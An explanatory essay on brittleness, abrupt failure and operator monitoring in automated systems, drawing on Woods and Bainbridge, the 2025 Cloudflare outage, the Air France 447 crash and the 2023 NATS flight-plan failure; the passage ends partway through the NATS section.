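# Brittleness and abrupt failure in automated systems, and what they mean for operator monitoring

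## What brittleness means and what a monitoring operator does

Automated systems fly aircraft, check flight plans, steer cars and run power stations, and AI agents now do programming and office work. Most of these systems still have an operator, who is responsible for watching the automation and intervening when it fails. The difficulty of that job depends a good deal on how the automation fails. If performance declines slowly and visibly, the operator has time to notice and act. But some systems work well up to a limit and lose most of their performance at once just beyond it. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this brittleness.

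In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. Those boundaries enclose the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which the makers designed, tested or trained the system. The usual opposite of brittleness is graceful degradation, a gradual and visible loss of performance as conditions worsen. Woods prefers a more demanding opposite that he calls graceful extensibility, the ability to keep meeting important goals past the boundaries by drawing on new resources and ways of working.

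### Two curves of performance

Picture a graph with performance on the vertical axis and stress, meaning the severity of conditions, on the horizontal. The brittle system's curve runs high and level to the edge of the envelope, then drops almost straight down. The gracefully degrading system starts lower and slopes gently, so that well past the edge it still does part of its job. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, drew these two curves at General Electric and borrowed the vocabulary of materials science for them. Hardness, H, is the area under the curve within tolerance. Ductility, D, is the area under it outside tolerance. Brittleness is the ratio H/D. They then wrote the value of a system to its user as

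$$\text{Utility} = P[x \in T]\,H\,U_{\text{normal}} + P[x \notin T]\,D\,U_{\text{robust}}$$

where P[x ∈ T] is the probability that conditions stay within tolerance, and the two U terms are what performance is worth to the user inside and outside it.

Suppose the brittle system has H = 100 and D = 10, and the ductile one has H = 90 and D = 60. If conditions stay within tolerance 99% of the time and performance counts equally inside and outside tolerance, the brittle system scores 99.1 and the ductile one 89.7. If performance outside tolerance counts 100 times as much, because that is where lives are at stake, the brittle system scores 109 and the ductile one 149.1. Designers who compare the systems only in normal operation will pick the brittle one, and Bush and colleagues remark that designers have rarely examined anything else.

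The ratio is more useful as a concept than as a measurement. Computing D requires deciding how far past the edge to look, and the edge is hard to find. Woods holds that the edge keeps shifting and that the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where it is.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, objected to graceful degradation in computers because a gradual decline makes it harder to monitor for failure, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In practice, this position is close to that of people who favor graceful degradation. A slow decline helps the operator only if the operator can see it, so the definition of graceful degradation has to include visibility.

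### Sudden handover, fail-stop and silent failure

When the main automation fails, the fallback may be a person, a simpler controller or a controlled stop, or there may be no fallback. If the fallback is a person, control passes from the automation to the operator. This is called a takeover, and it can be planned or forced.

A sudden handover is a forced takeover with little or no warning. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, describe the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 airliner near Chicago. The crew could see ice on the wings but did not know that the autopilot was working against a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, as designed. The aircraft then rolled sharply to the right and pitched down, and the crew could not recover.

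A fail-stop design shuts the system down when it detects a problem it cannot resolve. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and gives no sign that its output is wrong. One fault produced both patterns on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that an oversized file reached the module that scores requests to detect bots. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles the traffic, crashed and returned error pages. The crash had the effect of a fail-stop, although it resulted from an error the programmers had left unhandled. The older version kept running without errors but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

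When a system stops and shows an error page, engineers at least know where to start looking for the fault. But stopping is safe only if the process the system controls can also stop. Bainbridge noted that an aircraft in the air, for example, has to be stabilised.

### Four causes of abruptness

Hard thresholds are the simplest cause of abrupt failure. Many programs test an input against a fixed limit and reject whatever exceeds it. Cloudflare's module reserved memory for at most 200 "features", the traits of a request that a model uses to estimate whether a bot sent it. The model used about 60. A change to database permissions then duplicated rows in the file that lists the features, which pushed the count past 200, and the software failed. An operator could not have predicted the failure at 201 from the software's behaviour at 60, or even at 190. Cloudflare has since reported completing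 the work that would have avoided the outage, including safer ways of making configuration changes.

A feedback controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. The controller compares the actual state of a process with the desired one and corrects the difference. As a fault grows, the controller increases its correction, as it would for any other disturbance, so the output stays on target until the correction reaches its limit.

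Backups can share the flaw of the unit they replace. Suppose each of two units fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both units fail together on one demand in a million. If a single cause accounts for every failure, such as the same bad file read by the same code, both fail together on one demand in 1,000, so the backup adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent units in the same way. During the Cloudflare outage, engineers moved two services onto an older version of the proxy, which had the same problem with milder effects.

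Learned models can give confident output far outside their training data. A simple classifier computes a score s for each input and converts it to a probability, commonly with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If every training example scores between −2 and 2, the model's confidence on those examples never exceeds 88%. An unfamiliar input five times further out in the same direction scores 10, which the formula converts to 99.995%. The confidence rises with distance from the line between the two known categories, even though distance is no evidence that the input belongs to either. The formula does not check whether an input is unfamiliar, but developers can add separate checks that do.

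Whether better algorithms will eliminate brittleness has long been disputed. Woods has raised the problem since 1987, and in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* he complains that others play it down by saying the next advance in AI or control theory will solve it. He points to continuing collapses, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and an energy collapse in Texas. Neither was a failure of an AI algorithm, so they support his claim about complex systems in general better than they support any forecast about AI.

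### A hidden fault, worked with numbers

Suppose a controller can correct up to 10 units of disturbance, and a fault causes a disturbance that grows by 1 unit a minute. The display shows only the deviation, which is the part of the disturbance that the controller has not corrected.

| Minute | Disturbance | Correction | Deviation on display | Correction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
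| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, at the limit | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, after the controller disconnects | 10 | 0 | 10 | none |

Suppose an automated controller adds one unit of correction every minute to keep a process on target. For ten minutes the display shows no deviation, and an operator who then takes over has to handle all 10 units at once. Someone controlling the process by hand would have made each correction and would probably have begun to wonder why it was needed.

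The information was in the correction column all along. Woods calls using up such a reserve saturation, and he proposes comparing the remaining reserve with the demands still to come. An alarm on the correction would help, but its threshold is hard to set. Suppose ordinary gusts use up to 4 units for a few seconds at a time. An alarm at 3 units would sound throughout a rough flight, and one at 9 units would leave the operator a minute to respond. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, make this objection to simple threshold alarms, which designers often set to sound too early or too late. They ask for signals that escalate in stages as the automation nears its limit. In the example, a trend display would let the operator distinguish a steady rise in the correction from gusts within a few minutes.

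In February 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot held the aircraft steady until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilot recovered it, according to Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989). Sheridan and Nadler emphasize fatigue and boredom after a long flight, forgotten training, and poor indications. Norman emphasizes feedback. The autopilot had been turning the control wheel in front of the crew, but nothing drew their attention to it. A first officer flying by hand, he argues, would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. This comparison explains why a tired crew could miss a moving wheel. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on crews being rested, which is to have the autopilot report when its corrections are growing.

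Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested the mechanism on 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. Ice gradually weakened the elevator, the surface that controls pitch, and no instrument showed it. With the autopilot on, the control column crept forward and reached its stop after 92 seconds. Eight pilots noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Average detection times differed less (77.7 seconds with the autopilot and 69.8 by hand), and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Pilots took about 20 seconds to detect a gradual engine failure either way, and that failure did show on a gauge. So the autopilot seems to have hidden the fault mainly where no instrument revealed it. Even when flying by hand, the two pilots who noticed late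 had apparently been correcting for the ice without being aware of it.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers regard people as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. In her account, operators are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, which are monitoring the automation and taking over in rare emergencies. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

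Years of monitoring can leave an operator less able to take over in an emergency. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also need a working picture of what the process is doing at the moment, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control in order to form one. An operator who must take over in seconds has no such picture. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running, since it usually means that something is already wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day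 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies from 1950, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time, because companies install computers to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

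Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by counteracting the changes it causes in a variable, so no trend appears until the variable is beyond control. She therefore wanted the automation to monitor unusual movements of variables as well. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and she argued that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In slower failures, drilled responses can give operators more time. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or, if that is not possible, practise on simulators. The most successful automated systems, in which operators almost never have to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

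Much of this is reasoning from a modest number of studies. Later experiments tested her strong claim that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". The point about skills is harder to dispute because it follows from the division of labour.

### Noticing, diagnosing and intervening in time

Three things have to happen before a failure does harm. The operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and do something effective about it:

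t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(intervene) ≤ t(available)

By Prince's timeline, the Cloudflare outage took 3 minutes to detect, 126 to diagnose and 53 to repair. The first customer errors came at 11:28 (his opening paragraph gives 11:20). An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, engineers were confident of the trigger at 13:37, and a correct file was in place across the network at 14:30. Diagnosis took so long partly because the symptoms were misleading. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down, by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack.

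The stages can overlap. Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage at 13:05 with a workaround, half an hour before they were sure of the cause. Pilots may also have to act before they are sure of the cause. In the icing experiment, only six pilots named ice as the plausible cause, and others suspected a jammed elevator or shifted cargo.

Hidden compensation delays the operator in noticing a fault. In the worked example, the controller reaches its limit ten minutes after the fault begins. If harm follows two minutes later, an operator who sees only the deviation has two of the twelve minutes between fault and harm to diagnose the problem and act.

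### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's attitude to the automation, roughly a belief that it will do its job. Reliance is what the operator does, such as using the automation or checking it less. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but an overloaded operator may rely on a system he distrusts, and an operator who trusts the system may keep checking it because he is required to.

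Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators turned off the automatic control at night and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed to watch. She also mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. Relying too little on automation can therefore make performance worse. The opposite error is automation complacency, in which operators check automation less because it has been reliable, and so miss its failures or notice them late.

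Operators can reasonably check a system less after a long record of good performance, since their attention is limited. But a brittle system's record is good evidence only for conditions like those in which it was built up. Ten thousand hours without a failure in fair weather are good grounds for relying on an autopilot in fair weather, but not in ice. Conditions also matter when interpreting a single error, including in experiments on how errors change trust. If the error reveals a limit of the system's operating envelope, the operator has reason to check more closely near that limit, but not necessarily to trust the system less elsewhere.

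## Air France 447: iced speed sensors and a sudden return to manual flight

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots took over by hand. The aircraft was on the edge of a stall 46 seconds later, and they never recovered it from that stall. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents. The BEA used data from the flight recorders, which searchers raised from the ocean floor in 2011.

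In the China Airlines case, the autopilot masked a growing fault until it could correct no further. On flight 447, the automation detected the fault almost immediately and disconnected with a loud alarm. This is close to Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously. The crew noticed at once, and within 11 seconds one of them had said that the speeds were gone. But they never connected the lost speeds with the procedure for that failure or diagnosed the stall.

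### How the aircraft measured its speed

A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air without the effect of motion. The difference gives the speed, roughly as

$$v \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,(p_{\text{total}} - p_{\text{static}})}{\rho}}$$

where ρ is the density of the air. (A jet's computers also correct for the compression of air at high speed.) If a blockage cuts the measured difference to a quarter, the indicated speed halves.

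Ice crystals can block a speed probe without leaving ice that a pilot could see. They bounce off the outer surfaces, but some enter the tube and collect faster than the heater can melt them. The airspeed reading usually recovers within a minute or two. In a BEA example, an A330 cruising at 272 knots shows 97 knots. Its indicated altitude also drops by about 300 feet, because the computers use the speed reading to correct the altitude.

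The A330 has three probes, each supplying its own computer independently, but all three fly through the same cloud, so icing is a common-mode failure. The certification standard covered droplets of supercooled water up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C. Flight 447 was outside those conditions, at 35,000 feet and probably among ice crystals. Airbus held its probes to criteria well above the regulatory minimum, but in April 2009 it told Air France that crystal icing was a new phenomenon that the developers of the newest probe from the supplier Thales had not considered.

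### Why disagreement disconnects the automation

The flight-control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. Suppose the true speed is 275 knots and one probe ices up, so the readings are 275, 274 and 100. The median is 274, which is about right, and the computers reject the 100 because it is too far from the others. They then average the remaining two readings, and if those drift too far apart, they reject both.

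Suppose two probes ice up almost together and the readings are 275, 100 and 98 knots. The median is 100, so the computers select a wrong speed and the one correct reading, 275, looks faulty. To catch this, the computers also check how quickly the selected speed changes, and they treat a fall of more than 30 knots in one second as a fault.

Flight 447 seems to have been an example of the two-probe case. The first speed fell at 2:10:04 UTC, the second at some point between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, and the third at 2:10:07. According to the BEA, the fall in the first speed disconnected the autopilot and changed how the flight controls worked.

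A different pair of computers runs the autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power. They need at least two speed sources whose readings are consistent with the others. When the computer in charge of the autopilot rejected the first two sources, the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust disconnected a few seconds later, after the reading from the third source fell, and the engines stayed locked at their last setting until a pilot moved the thrust levers.

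There is good reason for the automation to disconnect when the speed readings are unreliable. On two earlier flights with iced probes, the autothrust stayed engaged, and the engines' fan speed swung between 48% and 100% as the automation responded to false readings. On two others, the crews re-engaged an autopilot because two of the speeds agreed again, although both were wrong.

### What alternate law takes away

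The A330's sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces using rules that Airbus calls control laws. Normal law limits pitch, bank, speed, structural load and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In normal law the computers keep the angle below the point of stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back.

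Alternate law removes this protection and leaves only a stall warning. In the version that flight 447 entered, the stick also controlled the roll surfaces directly, whereas in normal law it commands a rate of roll. A gust rolled the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot then moved the stick almost from stop to stop, and his inputs caused the rolling that followed.

The controls stayed in alternate law until impact, even though the BEA considers two of the three speeds valid again from 2:10:46, five seconds before the continuous stall warning began. One argument for this design is that probes that freeze and clear repeatedly could otherwise change the aircraft's handling every few seconds. But it meant that a brief sensor fault removed the stall protection for the rest of the flight.

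The computers also continued to trim the tailplane automatically to match the pilot's inputs. As he held the stick back, the tailplane moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there, which would have made short nose-down inputs less effective.

### From disconnection to impact

The capton had left for his rest period eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flight hours, was flying, and the copilot in the left seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring. The following sequence comes from the flight recorders, and some times are approximate.

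| Time | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | Autopilot disconnects, alternate law begins, the right-hand copilot takes control |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | Stall warning sounds for about a second, and again briefly at 2:10:13 |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | Speed on the left display is valid again, at 223 knots; the aircraft is above its cruising altitude and still climbing |
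| 2:10:51 | 46 | Continuous stall warning begins; the pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 2:11:06 | 61 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns |
| 2:11:45 | 100 | Speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot pushes the nose down; speeds become valid and the warning returns |
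| 2:14:17 | 252 | Ground proximity warning begins |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | Recordings end |

The interval from disconnection to the end of the recordings is 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

The climb in the first half minute did the most to put the aircraft at risk of a stall. The pilot raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft slowed as it climbed. At cruising altitude, the displayed speed is only about 40 knots above the speed at which the stall warning sounds. By 2:10:36 the aircraft had lost about 50 knots.

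A simulation by the BEA and Airbus indicates that the climb resulted mainly from the pilot's inputs. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

Why he pulled up is uncertain. The false drop of about 300 feet in indicated altitude would have given him some reason to climb, though not by 3,000 feet. He may also have feared flying too fast. Pilots learn that overspeed at high altitude is a serious danger, even though modern airliners tolerate it much better than older ones. An arrow beside the speed display, which predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, also jumped upward when the sensor cleared, because the computer treated the sensor's recovery as acceleration. The arrow could have shown strong acceleration around the time the stall warning began, when the aircraft was slowing down.

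### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a chirping sound and a warning light. It starts when the highest valid angle-of-attack reading exceeds a threshold. The displays do not show the angle. Two features of the warning's logic mattered on flight 447, and both depended on the measured speed.

The stall warning threshold varies with Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies faster. When all three probes were iced, the computers calculated a very low Mach number and raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle, so the warning cut out early. The BEA calculated that the second of the two short warnings should have lasted another two seconds and that a further one should have followed. The crew therefore first heard the warning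 as two bursts of about a second or less, which would have been easy to dismiss as false.

The other feature is a validity check. If all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The angle-of-attack sensor needs enough airflow to give a valid reading, and the designers included the check because invalid readings could set off false alarms.

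An airliner in flight should never be that slow, but its speed probes can give such a low reading in a deep stall because they face forward and the air reaches them steeply from below. At the last recorded moment, flight 447 was descending at 10,912 feet a minute, or 108 knots, with a ground speed of 107 knots. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees while its nose pointed 16 degrees up. Ignoring wind, the air met the wing at an angle of about 61 degrees.

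The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, with the angle of attack beyond 40 degrees. About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the measured speeds rose enough to count as valid, and the warning started again. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

The recordings do not show whether the pilot drew that conclusion. The warning started ten more times after 2:11:45, and the BEA linked two of those activations with nose-up inputs, so its return did not always follow a nose-down input. The logic was still misleading. Silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers had stopped checking for a stall, and the crew could not tell which from the warning alone. The warning therefore failed silently in the very condition it was meant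 to detect. A separate message that the stall warning was inoperative would have removed the ambiguity, although the crew already had many messages to read.

The pilots also may not have taken in the warning. The BEA cites studies in which people under heavy workload failed to respond to rare alarms, particularly when the sound conflicted with what they could see. This could plausibly have happened to a crew whose displays were changing every few seconds, but the studies were done in other settings, and the explanation cannot be tested for this crew.

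### Guidance bars that vanished and came back

The flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display. The bars show the pitch and roll that would keep the aircraft on a selected path, and a pilot flying by hand follows them by keeping them centred. They are on for most of an A330 flight.

The bars disappear when the computers lack two valid speed sources. They reappear automatically once two sources have agreed for about a second, unless the crew has switched them off, as the procedure for unreliable speeds requires. The crew of flight 447 did not switch them off, and the bars disappeared and reappeared several times.

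The bars also returned with a different target. Before the icing, they were set to hold the cruising altitude. Between 2:10:26 and 2:10:36 they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:42 for one of 1,400 feet a minute. They stayed in view from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40. The stall warning sounded for 49 seconds of that period, so the pilot was looking at guidance for a climb when he needed to lower the nose. Once the aircraft began to sink, the climb target could only have moved the pitch bar toward a higher nose.

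The pattern recurred in the later stages. One of the two late warnings that the BEA linked with a nose-up input came between 2:12:52 and 2:12:57, and the bars were visible from 2:12:52 to 2:12:58, still set for a climb. They overlapped because both the warning and the bars depended on valid speeds. This doesn't show that the pilot was following the bars. But whenever the speeds recovered, he could receive two signals at once that called for opposite actions, and the bars came from a system he should have turned off.

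### Thirteen crews who survived the same fault

Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before. The BEA studied 13 such events on A330 and A340 aircraft at five airlines, using recorded data and crew reports. The investigation's human-factors specialists asked whether a different crew on flight 447 would have responded the same way, and these events are the best available evidence on that question.

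| | The 13 earlier events | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected without crew action | All 13 | Yes |
| Controls changed to alternate law | All 13, in one case temporarily | Yes |
| Continuous loss of valid speed | Up to 3 minutes 20 seconds | 29 seconds on the left display |
| Stall warning | 9 | Yes |
| Signs that the crew applied the unreliable-speed procedure | None | None |
| Altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell to the sea |

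The sensor failure on flight 447 was not unusually long, and the automation responded much as it had in earlier incidents. The earlier pilots held a cruise attitude or descended, including after stall warnings, while the pilot of flight 447 climbed and then kept pulling the nose up after the continuous stall warning began. This difference strongly suggests that the crew's actions explain why this aircraft crashed and the other 13 did not.

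A TAM flight in November 2003, which the BEA left out of the 13 because there was no crew report, makes the comparison clearer. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them to the stop, and the nose rose to 13 degrees above level. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. A crew that pulled up abruptly could therefore still recover if it then treated the stall warning as genuine.

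The table also weakens any explanation that blames only the crew. None of the 13 crews seems to have applied the procedure that was supposed to make the failure safe, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable speed. In a wider set of 17 reports, many crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Some were so sure the speeds were wrong that they saw no use for a procedure whose title referred to doubtful speeds. The flight 447 crew's failure to find the right procedure was therefore typical, and the training and the procedure were at least partly at fault.

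The 13 events without a crash do not establish that the design was safe. Even if one such event in ten ended in a crash, the chance of 13 in a row without one would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The 13 were also not a random sample, because they were the events for which airlines had usable data.

On this evidence, the pilot's inputs caused the stall. The training and the procedure left crews to improvise, and the behaviour of the stall warning and the flight director bars made the stall harder to recognise. Better handling in the first minute would probably have saved the aircraft, but the design was safe only if every crew improvised well, and crews had been given no practice in doing so.

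### What the companies and the regulator knew

Airbus rated a sudden drop in several indicated speeds as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. The rating assumed that crews would be trained in a procedure for it, which in effect made them the fallback. The earlier events suggest that the training was not producing the expected response.

All three pilots of flight 447 had practised flying with unreliable speed readings on an A330 simulator within the previous 15 months. The exercise was set shortly after takeoff, in normal law and with no alarms. Air France and Airbus considered this the most critical case because the aircraft is close to the ground. The exercise therefore gave the pilots no practice at flying in alternate law in thin air with a stall warning sounding, as they later had to do.

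Bainbridge's concern about fading skills applies here too. In 2006, an internal Air France review found that long-haul pilots and those trained from scratch sometimes had weak piloting abilities. In 2008, Airbus advised Air France that pilots should use the memorised actions for unreliable speed only when safety was compromised, and it did not consider safety compromised in cruise.

The number of incidents was rising. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France pilots filed nine reports of unreliable speeds in cruise, seven of which mentioned the stall warning. After the accident, the airline found six more cases in its data. In a November 2008 note on the problem, it told its A330 and A340 pilots that crews had felt no approach to a stall despite the warning. The note did not repeat the procedure, and although it was accurate about those flights, a pilot could easily have taken it to mean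 that the warning was false.

In December 2008, Airbus presented 17 cases of temporary probe blockage to EASA, the European aviation safety regulator. Nine had occurred that year, and Airbus could not explain the increase. EASA concluded in March 2009 that the events did not justify requiring airlines to change the probes.

Air France decided in April 2009 to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet with the newer Thales model. Airbus had reported that this model seemed to perform significantly better, although Thales had designed it for heavy rain. The first batch arrived on 26 May, and mechanics fitted the new probes to the first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off with the original ones. It is impossible to know whether the new probes would have stayed clear.

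After the accident, the BEA issued 41 safety recommendations. Several concern the problems described above, including pilot training, simulators, cockpit ergonomics, certification and how airlines and manufacturers use incident reports. Air France later changed its aircraft equipment and maintenance, reference documents and crew training, and EASA took measures on certification and rulemaking.

### The criminal case

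Airbus and Air France stood trial in Paris for involuntary manslaughter. Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Lawyers for the victims' families argued that the companies had known about the probes and that the pilots had no training for such an emergency at high altitude, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made mistakes, but found no proof that those mistakes had caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed the acquittal.

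The appeal trial lasted eight weeks between September and December 2025. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted.

The 13 earlier events support the court's account of the causal chain. They fit less well with the word "solely", because those crews avoided a stall, while this crew's inputs stalled a controllable aircraft. However, a criminal court has to decide whether negligence contributed to the deaths in a way the law recognises, while an investigator trying to prevent the next accident can list both the pilots' errors and the companies' omissions. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reported that Airbus said it would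 appeal to France's highest court. That court would consider points of law and would not re-examine what happened in the cockpit.

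## The 2023 UK air traffic failure: one flight plan that stopped two computers

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, two computers that processed flight plans for British airspace failed together, much as the speed probes on flight 447 had. Both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the same message, a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Automatic processing was down for almost six hours, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, though it caused no reported safety incidents.

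The computers belonged to NATS, the company that provides air traffic control over the UK. The main account of the failure is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British aviation regulator. NATS also published its own investigation, which largely agrees with the review on the sequence of events but not on whether the design was sound.

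### How the software read the plan

A flight plan describes a route as a series of named waypoints. People in aviation know well that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share an abbreviation with another waypoint.

Eurocontrol, the organisation that manages air traffic flow across Europe, adds waypoints that the airline left out and sends the plan to the countries that need it. The message to NATS therefore contained both the airline's original list and a longer one. A NATS program called FPRSA-R had to extract the part of the route in UK airspace and pass it to the system that supplies controllers' screens. The CAA panel traced what it did:

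1. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV.
2. It searched for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so it was not in the airline's list, and the program correctly rejected it.
3. It rejected the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. It then tried DVL, which stands for Deauville in northern France. DVL was in the airline's list, so the program accepted it. But the airline's DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same abbreviation.
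5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program raised a critical exception, an error it could not handle while running normally, and disconnected itself.

The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected too.

### The case for stopping

This was a fail-stop design, and it worked as intended. Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and know their routes, speeds, altitudes and arrival times, and some of their tools use it to predict conflicts between aircraft. A wrong route could leave a controller talking to an aircraft whose details were missing or false. By stopping, the program kept the bad route off controllers' screens and set off an alarm.

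NATS gave the panel two reasons why the software did not skip the plan. The software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. It also could not pass the plan to staff, because the error prevented the checks that would have removed it from the queue. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer, added that the system must not lose messages. Airlines often send changes to an earlier plan, and a change can corrupt the record if the original is missing.

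These are reasons to handle a bad plan carefully, but they don't show that every other plan had to wait. The program could have set the plan aside, along with any later changes to it, and alerted staff, who already manually entered the few plans that the automation rejected. To guard against a wider fault, it could have stopped if several plans failed in quick succession. The panel also concluded that the design should have quarantined the plan. The absence of safety incidents supports the decision to keep the bad route from controllers, but it is weak evidence for stopping everything, because quarantining the plan would also have kept the route from them.

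### Why the backup gave no protection

The two computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, which protected against a power cut, a broken cable or a fire. But both ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a plan that stopped one would also stop the other. This is called a common-mode failure, and it can also affect a fleet of cars that share software or a network connection.

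NATS and Frequentis Comsoft said the backup existed mainly to cover hardware failures and failed connections. When asked, Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main computer.

Another option is to run differently written software on the backup. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but it told the panel that development, integration and safety checks made this expensive. Neither company knew of an air traffic provider that did it for flight plans. Two versions can still share a mistake if they follow the same faulty specification. Here, NATS's design document had described the relevant case and the programmers had missed it, so a second team might well have got it right.

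### What the engineers could see

The engineers on duty received alarms immediately, then spent more than four hours diagnosing the failure. According to NATS, the log recorded that the system had stopped and when, but did not describe the problem.

They tried restarting the program, a sensible response to many software faults, but this could not work here because of how a separate message switch delivered flight plans. The switch kept each plan in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that the plan had been processed. FPRSA-R had stopped before confirming the bad plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Whenever the connection came back, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again.

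Staff had created a separate "pause" queue to hold messages while they worked, as the procedure suggested. It caught new messages but did not move the one already pending. The engineers believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for more complicated faults inside FPRSA-R. The manufacturer worked out from more detailed logs that one message was arriving repeatedly, but the incident team did not request those logs until 12:26, almost four hours after the failure.

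### How the problem reached the manufacturer

NATS organised its technical support in four levels. The first was the engineers on duty, who each covered 50 to 60 systems. The next three were an on-call specialist, a design expert who worked office hours, and the manufacturer. The specialist was at home on the bank holiday.

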